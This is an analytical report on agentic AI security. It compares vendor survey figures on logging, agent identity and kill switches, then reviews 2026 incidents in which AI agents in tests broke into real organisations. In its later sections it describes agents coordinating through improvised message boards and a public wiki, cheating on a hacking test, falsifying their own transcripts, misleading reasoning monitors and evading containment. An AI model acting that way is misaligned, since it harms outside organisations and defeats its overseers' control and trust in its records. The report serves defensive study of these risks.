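Akto's vendor survey, *The 2025 State of Agentic AI Security Report* (2025), has figures on inventories. Freestone's *15 AI Security Lessons From Black Hat and Ai4 2026* (2026) reports figures from a July survey in which another vendor, Kiteworks, asked 459 leaders about ways to contain AI systems.

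| Control | What respondents reported | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Logging | 89% have some observability; 62% can inspect individual steps and tool calls | LangChain |
| | 45% have end-to-end session tracing; 43% have context-aware audit logs; 19% have none of these controls | Cloud Security Alliance for Strata |
| | 46% cannot easily produce a complete 30-day audit trail for an agent | SecureWorld on EMA |
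| | 47% of agents are not actively monitored and secured | Gravitee |
| Separate identity | 36% give agents dedicated identities; 52% use application or workload identities | Baron |
| | 54.5% require unique identities and enforce this; 32.2% require them but enforce it inconsistently | SecureWorld on EMA |
| Shared or static credentials | 43% use shared service accounts; 31% let agents use a person's identity | Baron |
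| | 44% use or plan to use static API keys | Cloud Security Alliance for Strata |
| | 67% rely on static credentials for AI systems | Teleport |
| Inventory | 21% have a real-time registry; 32% have one that is not real-time | Cloud Security Alliance for Strata |
| | 21% have a fully maintained inventory of agents and their MCP connections | Akto |
| | 47% cannot reliably inventory their agents | SecureWorld on EMA |
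| Investigation | 28% can reliably trace actions to a person or system in all environments; 46% only in some | Cloud Security Alliance for Strata |
| | 32% can very clearly tell agents' actions from people's | Baron |
| | 26% are very confident they could prove an agent caused an incident | Arkose Labs |
| Stopping agents | 29% are very confident they could revoke access quickly; 7% have no clear way to do it | Baron |
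| | 32% can detect and contain an out-of-scope action automatically within minutes | SecureWorld on EMA |
| | No single containment control, including a kill switch, is in use at more than 31% | Freestone on Kiteworks |
| | 21% have a formal process for retiring agents | Cloud Security Alliance for Token |

Respondents to Baron's survey could choose several answers on identity, so one company can appear under both dedicated identities and shared accounts. Some may have had no agents to identify, since 18% said they used none. Only 15% said agents were not used in production, though that group should include everyone who used no agents. Some people must have understood the questions differently or answered carelessly.

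### Observability for 89%, full traceability for 28%

LangChain's 89% is for "some form of observability", which might include just a dashboard of response times. That may explain why it is so much higher than the 28% who told the Cloud Security Alliance that they could trace agents' actions everywhere. LangChain's figure drops to 62% for tracing that shows individual steps and tool calls. The invoice company could truthfully claim to have such tracing with OpenTelemetry's default settings, even though its traces would omit the account number.

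In the Strata survey, 74% of respondents said they could trace actions in at least some environments, and 28% said they could do so in all of them. Both figures come from the same people, so comparing them is a fairer test of the effect of strictness than comparing the two surveys. The difference is 46 points, compared with 61 points between the surveys, so strictness could account for most of the conflict.

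The respondents' jobs probably account for some of the rest. Developers can report on agents they built themselves, whereas security chiefs have to report on agents that other departments built or bought. Two surveys by Okta, an identity company, also found different levels of confidence among people in different jobs. In *AI Agents at Work 2026* (2026), 90% of executives were confident of their organisation's visibility into AI tools. In *Global CISO Insights 2026* (2026), fewer than half of the security chiefs could confidently say where their agents were and what they could access. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the first covered AI tools and the second covered agents.

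Sponsors' interests may widen the gap by raising the higher figure and lowering the lower one. LangChain sells a monitoring product and calls tracing "table stakes", which makes a team without it feel behind. A company selling identity controls gains more from a figure showing that most of its potential customers lack them. Each could have this effect through its choice of questions and headlines, without falsifying anything.

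According to SecurityInfoWatch's *As Agentic AI Scales, Enterprises Face Gaps in Detection and Control*, EMA asked whether companies could produce a trail of all of an agent's actions "easily and completely". The 46% who said they couldn't would include any company that needed a week's work to assemble the record.

Agreement with a survey statement is even weaker evidence that an organisation has a control. In Baron's survey, 69% agreed that they could trace an agent's actions to the underlying context or initiator, but only 25% agreed "strongly", while 44% agreed "somewhat". Counting only the strongest answers brings that survey's results much closer together, at 25% for tracing an action and 32% for telling agents from people. Arkose's 26% and the Strata survey's 28% fall in the same range. About three in ten companies therefore seem willing to claim full confidence in an investigation.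 The surveys' sponsors all sell similar products, which makes the agreement between their results less reassuring.

### Conflicts over identities and inventories

EMA and Baron report very different figures for shared credentials, perhaps because they asked different questions. Only 3% of EMA's respondents acknowledged that agents still share or inherit credentials, while 43% of Baron's reported shared service accounts. EMA apparently made respondents choose one description of their policy, so a company that required unique identities but enforced the rule loosely would be counted in the middle category (32.2%), even if many of its agents shared a key. Baron let respondents report every arrangement they used. Baron's question is more informative for an investigator, because a single shared account can make the evidence unreliable even at a company with a good policy.

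Together, the Strata and EMA surveys suggest that roughly half of companies have a list of their agents and that fewer than half of those lists are current. In the Strata survey, 21% had a real-time registry and 32% had one that lagged behind, for a total of 53%. In EMA's survey, 47% couldn't reliably inventory their agents, so presumably the other 53% could. The match between the two figures may be a coincidence.

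Confidence is a poor substitute for a list. In the Token survey, 68% of respondents were highly confident of their visibility into agents, yet 82% had discovered unknown agents in the past year. If everyone answered both questions, at least

68% + 82% − 100% = 50%

had done both. Some of them may have become confident because a new search tool had just found the missing agents. The 41% who had found unknown agents more than once have less reason for confidence.

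The same calculation applies to permissions in EMA's survey, where 94% were at least somewhat confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, and 32.7% gave agents only the access a task required. The gap is much smaller if only the 48.5% who were "very confident" are counted, a figure missing from Cequence's headline. Randolph Barr, Cequence's chief information security officer, told SecureWorld that such confidence usually measures "compliance, not cyber", because people complete an approval process and assume the result is secure.

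### How figures change in retelling

In the Strata survey, 44% of respondents used or planned to use static API keys. The sponsor's own page describes them as the 44% who "rely on" such keys (Strata, 2026), which counts planned use as current use. Zenity's chief executive described agents exceeding their permissions as routine for nine in ten organisations, although 53% of respondents had reported it. He apparently counted all respondents except the 8% who said it never happened, including any who didn't know.

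Baron's 68% is the share of respondents who did not say they could "very clearly" distinguish agents' actions from people's. The report's summary drops "very". *When an AI agent acts on its own, who answers for it?* (Stojan, 2026) takes the number from a later research note and presents it as the share that "cannot reliably tell" the two apart in logs, but the 68% may include respondents who usually can.

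Arkose's 26% has a similar problem, because its report describes the question in two ways. One version is about proving that an agent was involved in an incident, and the other is about proving that the agent caused it. In the invoice case, a payment log could prove that the agent was involved but not that it caused the incident.

Deloitte reports that about 80% of organisations lack mature governance for agents, and gives decision limits, real-time monitoring and audit trails as examples of such governance. Because the question is so broad, even Deloitte's original figure doesn't show how many organisations lack each control. A company with excellent audit trails but no written decision limits could fall within the 80%.

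### What counts as an incident?

Surveys also differ on how often agents cause trouble. The highest figure comes from Economist Enterprise's *AI agents are breaking things and organisations know it* (2026), a study supported by the data-security company Rubrik.

| What respondents reported | Share | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| A security incident involving an agent in the past year | 47% | Cloud Security Alliance for Zenity |
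| An AI-related security incident, experienced or strongly suspected | 59% | Teleport |
| An agent-related incident in the past year | 65% | Cloud Security Alliance for Token |
| An agent acting outside its intended scope | 65% | SecureWorld on EMA |
| An agent-related security or privacy incident in the past year, experienced or suspected | 88% | Gravitee |
| A disruptive agent-related incident | 98% | Economist Enterprise |

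Chance doesn't explain the 18-point difference between the Zenity and Token surveys, which had the same organiser and similar respondents and ran only a few months apart. If both samples were random, a difference of more than about 7 points would be unlikely. Agents may have caused more problems by January, but the looser phrase "agent-related incident" probably also contributed to the difference.

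EMA's 65% consists of 29% that suffered a measurable impact and 36% that caught the action before it had one. In the Token survey, by contrast, every reported incident had a material business impact. Those companies probably had minor incidents too but didn't think of them as incidents.

Teleport argues for tighter permissions by comparing incident rates, which were 76% among companies whose AI systems had excessive access and 17% among those that limited access to the task. If those two groups make up the whole sample, the overall rate of 59% implies that the group that limited access had about 59 companies, of which ten reported an incident. A company may also conclude that an agent had too much access only after the agent has caused an incident. The result supports tighter permissions, but it can't show how many incidents they would prevent.

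### Self-reports beside measured sessions

Arkose also measures agents' visits to websites. Stojan reports that Arkose classed 77.4% of agent sessions in the third quarter of 2026 as legitimate, and that 97.7% of these carried no verified disclosure of what the agent was or whom it represented. Out of every 1,000 agent sessions, about 774 were classed as legitimate, and about 18 of those carried a verified disclosure.

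That low figure can be true even though 54.5% of companies in EMA's survey enforce unique identities. An agent may have its own certificate inside a company's network but send no identification to outside websites. Many agents that visit websites are also used by consumers, whom EMA didn't survey. The low figure fits the earlier finding that only one of 30 prominent agent products signed its web requests.

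Measurement doesn't depend on respondents knowing their own systems, but it has other problems. Arkose's software identifies which sessions come from agents and which agents are legitimate, and Arkose sells that software to websites that need to make these distinctions. The session data doesn't show whether the companies running the agents kept logs.

### Few questions about agents working together

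Nearly all these questions are about individual agents. Baron asked whether companies can tell agents from people but didn't ask whether they can tell one agent from another. The 30-day audit trail in EMA's question covers one specific agent, so it doesn't have to show how one agent's output led to another's action.

EMA reports that more than 43% of companies had between six and 20 distinct agents, and nearly 40% had more than 20. SecureWorld calls these "multi-agent portfolios", but the agents in them may never interact. Reid and colleagues found that few companies had deliberately connected their agents, so the survey figures can't show how well companies control agents they have connected.

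### What practitioners say they record

Practitioners rarely say in public what their own agents' logs contain, perhaps because the details would help an attacker. The most specific account is advice from Goli (2026), a senior AI engineer at the US bank Capital One. *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer About Every AI Agent* recommends recording an agent's permissions when it acted, the policy version that allowed the action, and the source of anything it read beforehand. Goli doesn't say whether Capital One records all this. She would accept less logging for an agent that summarises public documents than for one that can move money, since only the second can do much damage.

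*AI tests the limits of enterprise security governance* (Markovic, 2026) describes interviews by AWS with 154 executives. Some of their organisations redacted data involving salaries, personnel decisions or private messages before an AI system processed it, which also kept the redacted text out of the system's traces. But a company that redacted suppliers' account numbers in the same way would lose the detail that links the four fraudulent invoices.

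At the Brazilian bank Bradesco, chief data officer Rafael Cavalcanti built a decision tree that sets controls according to whether a project uses personal data, runs live, or needs a person to stay involved. Privacy worries can arise even when nobody reads individual messages. Roberta Schwartz, an executive at the hospital Houston Methodist, recalled a doctor who assumed that an AI project let managers read his messages. Staff used the system for a year before they trusted that it reported only general patterns. A company that starts storing the full text of employees' conversations with agents can expect similar suspicion, which would be more justified because the company would hold the actual messages.

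Others describe more basic gaps. Henri Du Plessis, who manages security engineering at Toyota Connected North America, told Akto that visibility was among his biggest concerns. Chris Sedore, Boston University's chief information officer, estimated that 40% to 50% of people there use AI at least weekly, some of it outside the systems the university provides. The university can't log agents it doesn't know about, and it couldn't include them in a survey response.

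## What have incidents shown about these controls?

In the best-documented incidents of 2025 and 2026, companies usually had records of what their agents did but looked at them too late. Anthropic discovered in August 2026 that one of its models had broken into real systems in January. OpenAI's responders noticed in June 2026 that agents in a test were using an improvised message board, but let the test continue. Two weeks later, OpenAI's agents broke into another company. These were accidents in the developers' own tests, with some safeguards switched off, so they are better evidence about logging and search than about how often ordinary companies' agents fail.

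### Four break-ins in old transcripts

Anthropic measures its models' hacking ability with exercises in which a model has to break into a machine in a fictional scenario and retrieve hidden data. Its September 2026 assessment covers four incidents in exercises built by the same outside partner. The prompts stated that Claude had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, and Claude entered real organisations' systems. In one exercise, it attacked a company that shared its name with the fictional target and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data.

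Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three break-ins that neither Anthropic nor the affected organisations had detected before Anthropic reviewed its test runs. The company began reviewing 141,006 runs on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar incident, and found the break-ins the next day. The earliest dated from April. In one case, Claude had uploaded a malicious package to a public software registry. The registry's security systems removed it after about an hour, but 15 real systems had already run it.

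That review missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic came across them in August while gathering material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and found a fourth break-in, from January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, including the logs of agents that other agents had started. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as public addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe.

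Anthropic could find the four incidents because it knew what to look for. They consisted of seven runs, about one in 69 million of the transcripts searched.

Anthropic also still had the transcripts. If it had deleted them after two months, it would have lost the records of the January and April runs before anyone searched for them. Such slow discovery is another reason to keep audit records for years.

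Even full transcripts were not enough to establish why the models acted as they did. In July, Anthropic concluded that Claude had attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the simulation. In September, the company wrote that it had relied too heavily on what Claude said it believed. Its researchers had restarted one model, Claude Mythos 5, from points in its transcript and given it clearer evidence that the targets were real. The model's actions barely changed until that evidence was unambiguous.

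A model's stated reasons can mislead a monitor too. Anthropic tested its newer monitors on three of the incidents. Monitors that read a model's reasoning after the run would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the reasoning made it look as if nothing real was at stake. Monitors that block actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably. A rule in ordinary code, such as an alert whenever a supposedly offline machine contacts a public address, wouldn't depend on the model's reasoning.

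Each break-in involved one instance of Claude working alone, so the incidents don't show how well agent identity controls or detection of coordinated attacks work. Anthropic has since expanded its monitoring and set requirements for partners that run unreleased models without safeguards.

Other developers had similar accidents. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), a page from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, describes Meta's disclosure that a model in development had hacked an outside system. Meta also traced the problem to a testing company's misconfiguration. Google has confirmed that its models entered real companies' systems during tests, three of them according to The Indian Express (September 2026). The UK's AI Security Institute reported an incident with Mythos 5 in its own tests, but the testers had deliberately given the model internet access, according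 to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

When a contractor builds the test environment, either side may assume that the other is monitoring it. Anthropic acknowledges that both it and its partner could have reviewed the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. A company that runs its agents on a vendor's platform could have the same problem unless the contract specifies who reviews the logs.

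### How OpenAI's agents found one another

The incident most relevant to multi-agent systems began as an accident at OpenAI and ended as an intrusion at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI was training and testing agents in separate, closed environments. Many of the agents could fetch software from the same internal server, and according to OpenAI's technical report, they shared a credential for it. In May 2026, an agent that lacked a file left a note on the server asking others to upload it. Other agents found and answered such notes, and the server became a message board. The agents didn't have to exploit any flaw to use it this way.

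*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the board between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents were trying to cheat on a hacking test, often because their own task was impossible. The table shows what OpenAI's staff knew at each stage.

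| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff knew or did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Posted the first request on the server | No known response |
| About 26 May | Reached the internet through the server | An internal team observed message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator access to the server | An alert led responders to the message board; on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
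| 4–5 July | Overloaded the server | Responders found unauthorised accounts and took the server offline |
| 8 July | Set up a new board on the rebuilt server | The tests had resumed the day before |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face's production systems | OpenAI did not know |
| 19–20 July | Gained further access inside OpenAI | An alert led to an investigation, which connected OpenAI's agents with the break-in |

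On 27 June the records existed, an alert went off and responders correctly identified the message board. More logging would probably not have changed the outcome, because the on-call staff had the evidence and judged it harmless. Incident response leaders did not grasp how important the agents' messages were even after the outage in July. OpenAI is now writing rules for when staff must escalate such behaviour, and unauthorised coordination between agents is one of the triggers.

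OpenAI's monitoring also had gaps. The company told reporters it had closely monitored only its "highest risk workloads", according to Fortune (2026). Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told the magazine that watching agents' logs was "101 of agent monitoring". OpenAI says its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI had already studied this incident in detail, so the monitoring may do worse on an unfamiliar one.

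### Two companies compare their records

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, explains that a language model sorted the company's security alerts and that linking several signals revealed the break-in. The company then used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, which took hours instead of the usual days. Commercial models refused to help because the logs were full of attack commands, so Hugging Face ran an open-weight model on its own computers. A company that plans to investigate with AI should test beforehand whether the model will process such logs.

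These records showed what the agents had done but not whose agents they were. Hugging Face did not know which model was behind the attack. OpenAI had the agents' transcripts but did not yet know of the attack. On 17 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the intrusion had affected its data.

OpenAI's investigators made the connection three days later, when they found credentials for Hugging Face among files that the agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response. Its records also contained the name of OpenAI's internal server and the same storage account. Each company had part of the evidence, and these few rare details linked the two parts.

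This search across organisations succeeded, but it was unusual. Neither company could query the other's records, so their staff had to compare notes. They had an obvious reason to talk because Hugging Face had published an account of its incident. A smaller victim that had not disclosed its incident might have waited much longer for an explanation.

The attack ran over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day, which suggests that they previously could take longer.

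### One credential, many agents

The shared credential made it harder to tell the agents apart. Investigators relied partly on the names agents had given themselves on the message board, some of which were confusing. One agent called itself PHASEONE10841, after its task, and another agent with the same task later chose PHASEONE with a different suffix. Wijk and colleagues at first took "PHASEONE" for a phase of the agents' project, and learned only on their third visit to OpenAI that it was an agent's name.

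The mistake mattered because the second PHASEONE agent coordinated much of the work. It sent an estimated 10% of all assignments on the board during its active periods, and the agents that accepted them often passed parts on to others. In a random sample of 30 agents' runs, nine had received an assignment that originated with this agent. Because the sample is small, the true share could be anywhere from about 17% to 48%. Investigators could have counted the assignments directly if the agents had had verified identities and used a channel that recorded each delegation.

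Separate identities would not have prevented the message board. In early July, OpenAI removed the shared credential from new workloads. The agents then left messages in the names of folders on the rebuilt server, using only the permissions for installing software. To stop them, OpenAI would have had to hide each agent's activity on the server from the other agents. It eventually removed the server from this research environment.

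The agents also tried to falsify their own records. They wrongly believed that the test's scoring program would read their transcripts to check how they had obtained the answer. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts examined. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors read. Both statements could be correct if the monitors used a different record from the transcripts given to the outside investigators. Either way, a separate network log would let investigators check the transcripts.

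Complete records didn't produce agreement on the agents' motives either. OpenAI describes them as searching online for solutions to the test. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring program worked.

### What survived the clean-up

OpenAI rebuilt the server on 6 July, which removed the old messages, but the agents had a new message board on 8 July. OpenAI had trained its research model while the earlier board existed, and training had sometimes rewarded agents for using improvised channels. The model kept what it had learned after the rebuild. In a later review of one training run, OpenAI found that serious cases of unauthorised communication had risen sharply. A model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, are therefore another kind of persistent state, and restoring a server or an agent's memory does not change them.

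On 19 July, agents running on a different model found keys and code left over from the earlier attack in a part of the server that anyone could read, and used them to regain administrator access. Responders then disabled 311 message-board repositories and removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created. They also began rebuilding the whole cluster, including its database and storage. Rebuilding is slower than deleting known traces, but safer when responders can't be sure they have found every trace.

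OpenAI's inventory was also incomplete. By 23 July staff had reported that all workloads using the research model's family had been shut down, but on 29 July OpenAI found and stopped another, little-used version.

### Did the agents' cooperation matter?

Measuring the message board's effect would require repeating the test with the board blocked, as Yang and colleagues propose for multi-agent failures generally. Without that comparison, the evidence is mixed. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents achieved things together that they could not have achieved alone, often because some risked failing their own task to gather information for the rest. The agents also shared stolen credentials, so one could start from another's progress. But Claude broke into real systems without any help, so a break-in does not require cooperation. Cooperation probably did increase the scale of the break-in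 by the agents that shared the message board.

OpenAI's agents also used a public website to communicate. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports that outside researchers found 18,000 posts on a German wiki, written over six weeks under 3,700 names the agents gave themselves. This too was an accident. The wiki's administrator was already deleting pages in June, but the researchers published their findings only on 4 September.

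The names could not prove who ran the agents or how many there were, since one agent can use several names. According to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions*, the researchers found related traffic from OpenAI's web-fetching service and visits from internet addresses associated with the company. If the agents had signed their requests, the administrator could have identified their operator in June and asked it to stop them.

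In another simulated experiment, OpenAI produced malicious instructions that copy themselves, according to 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report. An agent that follows the instructions repeats them in its output, which can lead the next agent to do the same. OpenAI observed no effects outside the simulation.

### An alert in 15 minutes, and a new stop button

OpenAI had another accident on 20 September, and this time it noticed quickly. An agent in a training run was supposed to search a stored copy of the web. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that the agent found a gap in the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later, according to 北京商报.

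OpenAI stopped the run, then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models and any use of them with tools. The pause ended on 1 October, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. The company had wrongly assumed that the agent couldn't reach the live internet, but its monitoring detected the access, as it had also assumed. OpenAI decided to start a new training run instead of resuming the affected one, which avoids carrying over whatever the model had learned from its escape.

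Stopping the run may have been harder than detecting the problem. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that OpenAI's kill switch failed. OpenAI's *Control Room* later described a central system for tracking and stopping models. The system covers every research job in which a model produces output, and halts that output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop. If Control Room fails, the models stop as well.

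The 35 seconds start only after somebody decides to act. In its August plan, OpenAI aimed to notify staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaced. Staff who couldn't rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes were expected to pause the activity. If both steps took the full time, the agents would stop about an hour after monitoring first picked up the activity. That would have been useful at Hugging Face, where the agents needed almost 13 hours to get from one machine to administrator access across several clusters, but it would be too slow to stop an invoice payment. A faster switch would not have helped on 27 June, because nobody chose to use one.

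OpenAI also now monitors all internal uses of its models that involve tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (Campbell, 2026) reports that OpenAI's most advanced models will no longer have internet access during training. That may be practical for a research laboratory, but a company whose agents deal with customers and suppliers usually can't cut them off from the outside world, so it has to rely more on permissions and monitoring.

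### An attack that the model's provider detected

Criminals and governments also deliberately use agents in attacks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025, attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group, and made public about two months later. Smith (2025) reports that Anthropic called it the first documented large-scale cyberattack carried out mostly by AI.

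The case shows that a provider can catch an attack on other organisations from its own service records. Anthropic has continued to find such operations, and its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including cyber operations, fraud and surveillance. Anthropic says it shared intelligence with the authorities and industry partners where appropriate.

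A deployer can't count on such a warning. Hugging Face noticed the attack on it before OpenAI did, even though OpenAI ran the attacking models and held their transcripts. Attackers can also run an open-weight model on their own computers, in which case no provider has records to search.

### The cases by control

In the table, "untested" means that the case offers little evidence about a control.

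| Case | Who noticed | Logging | Agent identity | Stored state | Search across agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's four test incidents (accidents) | Anthropic, up to seven months later | Full transcripts existed, but nobody reviewed them in time | Untested, since each agent worked alone | Untested | Found all four known incidents, after a first search missed one |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face (accident for one, intrusion for the other) | Hugging Face within days; OpenAI saw early signs but made the link a week after the attack | Worked at Hugging Face; OpenAI had records but monitored too few workloads | Weak, because agents shared a credential | Failed at first, since keys and learned behaviour survived the rebuild | Worked once the two companies compared records |
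| Posts on the German wiki (accident) | The site's administrator by June; researchers published in September | Network records helped to identify OpenAI | Missing, since agents chose their own names | The administrator had to delete pages by hand | Outside researchers connected the posts |
| OpenAI's September incident (accident) | OpenAI's monitoring, within 15 minutes | Worked | Untested | OpenAI abandoned the affected run | Untested |
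| Espionage campaign (attack) | Anthropic, in September 2025 | The provider's records worked | Untested | Untested | Probably helped, but Anthropic has not published a detection rate |

Logging has the best record in these cases. There is much less evidence for agent identity, partly because three of the cases did not depend on it. None of the five shows a company using provenance records to restore a multi-agent system's memory entry by entry. OpenAI rebuilt its systems or abandoned its training run instead.

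### The incidents nobody finds

The good record of logging is partly a result of how incidents become public. A company without logs is less likely to discover an incident, and if it does, it has less to publish. Suppose that agents cause 200 serious incidents, half of them at companies with good logs. Those companies discover 60 of their 100 incidents, while the others discover ten. If each group publishes 30% of what it discovers, the public learns of

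60 × 0.3 = 18 incidents with logs and 10 × 0.3 = 3 without.

In this hypothetical example, about 86% of the published cases would involve good logs, although only half of all the incidents did. Some bias of this kind is almost unavoidable.

Without transcripts, the real incidents would probably have remained unknown or been blamed on human hackers. Anthropic searched its transcripts only after OpenAI's disclosure, and the organisations its models had broken into didn't know about the break-ins. Even a company that looks for an incident can miss it if its logs are incomplete, as could have happened with the Copilot audit-log flaw. Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts, but it may have missed a break-in that left none of the signs its first scan looked for.

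Companies also choose what to publish. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks*, OpenAI delayed disclosing the wiki incident while it dealt with the Hugging Face attack, and is now working on a framework for disclosing such cases. Independent investigators depend on a company's cooperation too. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report by Wijk and colleagues, who say the company removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted. They also say that worry about discouraging other developers from inviting in outside investigators affected some of their wording, but they stand by their findings.

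All five cases come from companies that develop AI models. These companies keep transcripts for research and employ people who can interpret them. An ordinary company whose agent pays a thief may record the loss as invoice fraud or a clerical error and never learn that its agent followed a hidden instruction. The case would appear only in payment fraud statistics, if it was counted at all.
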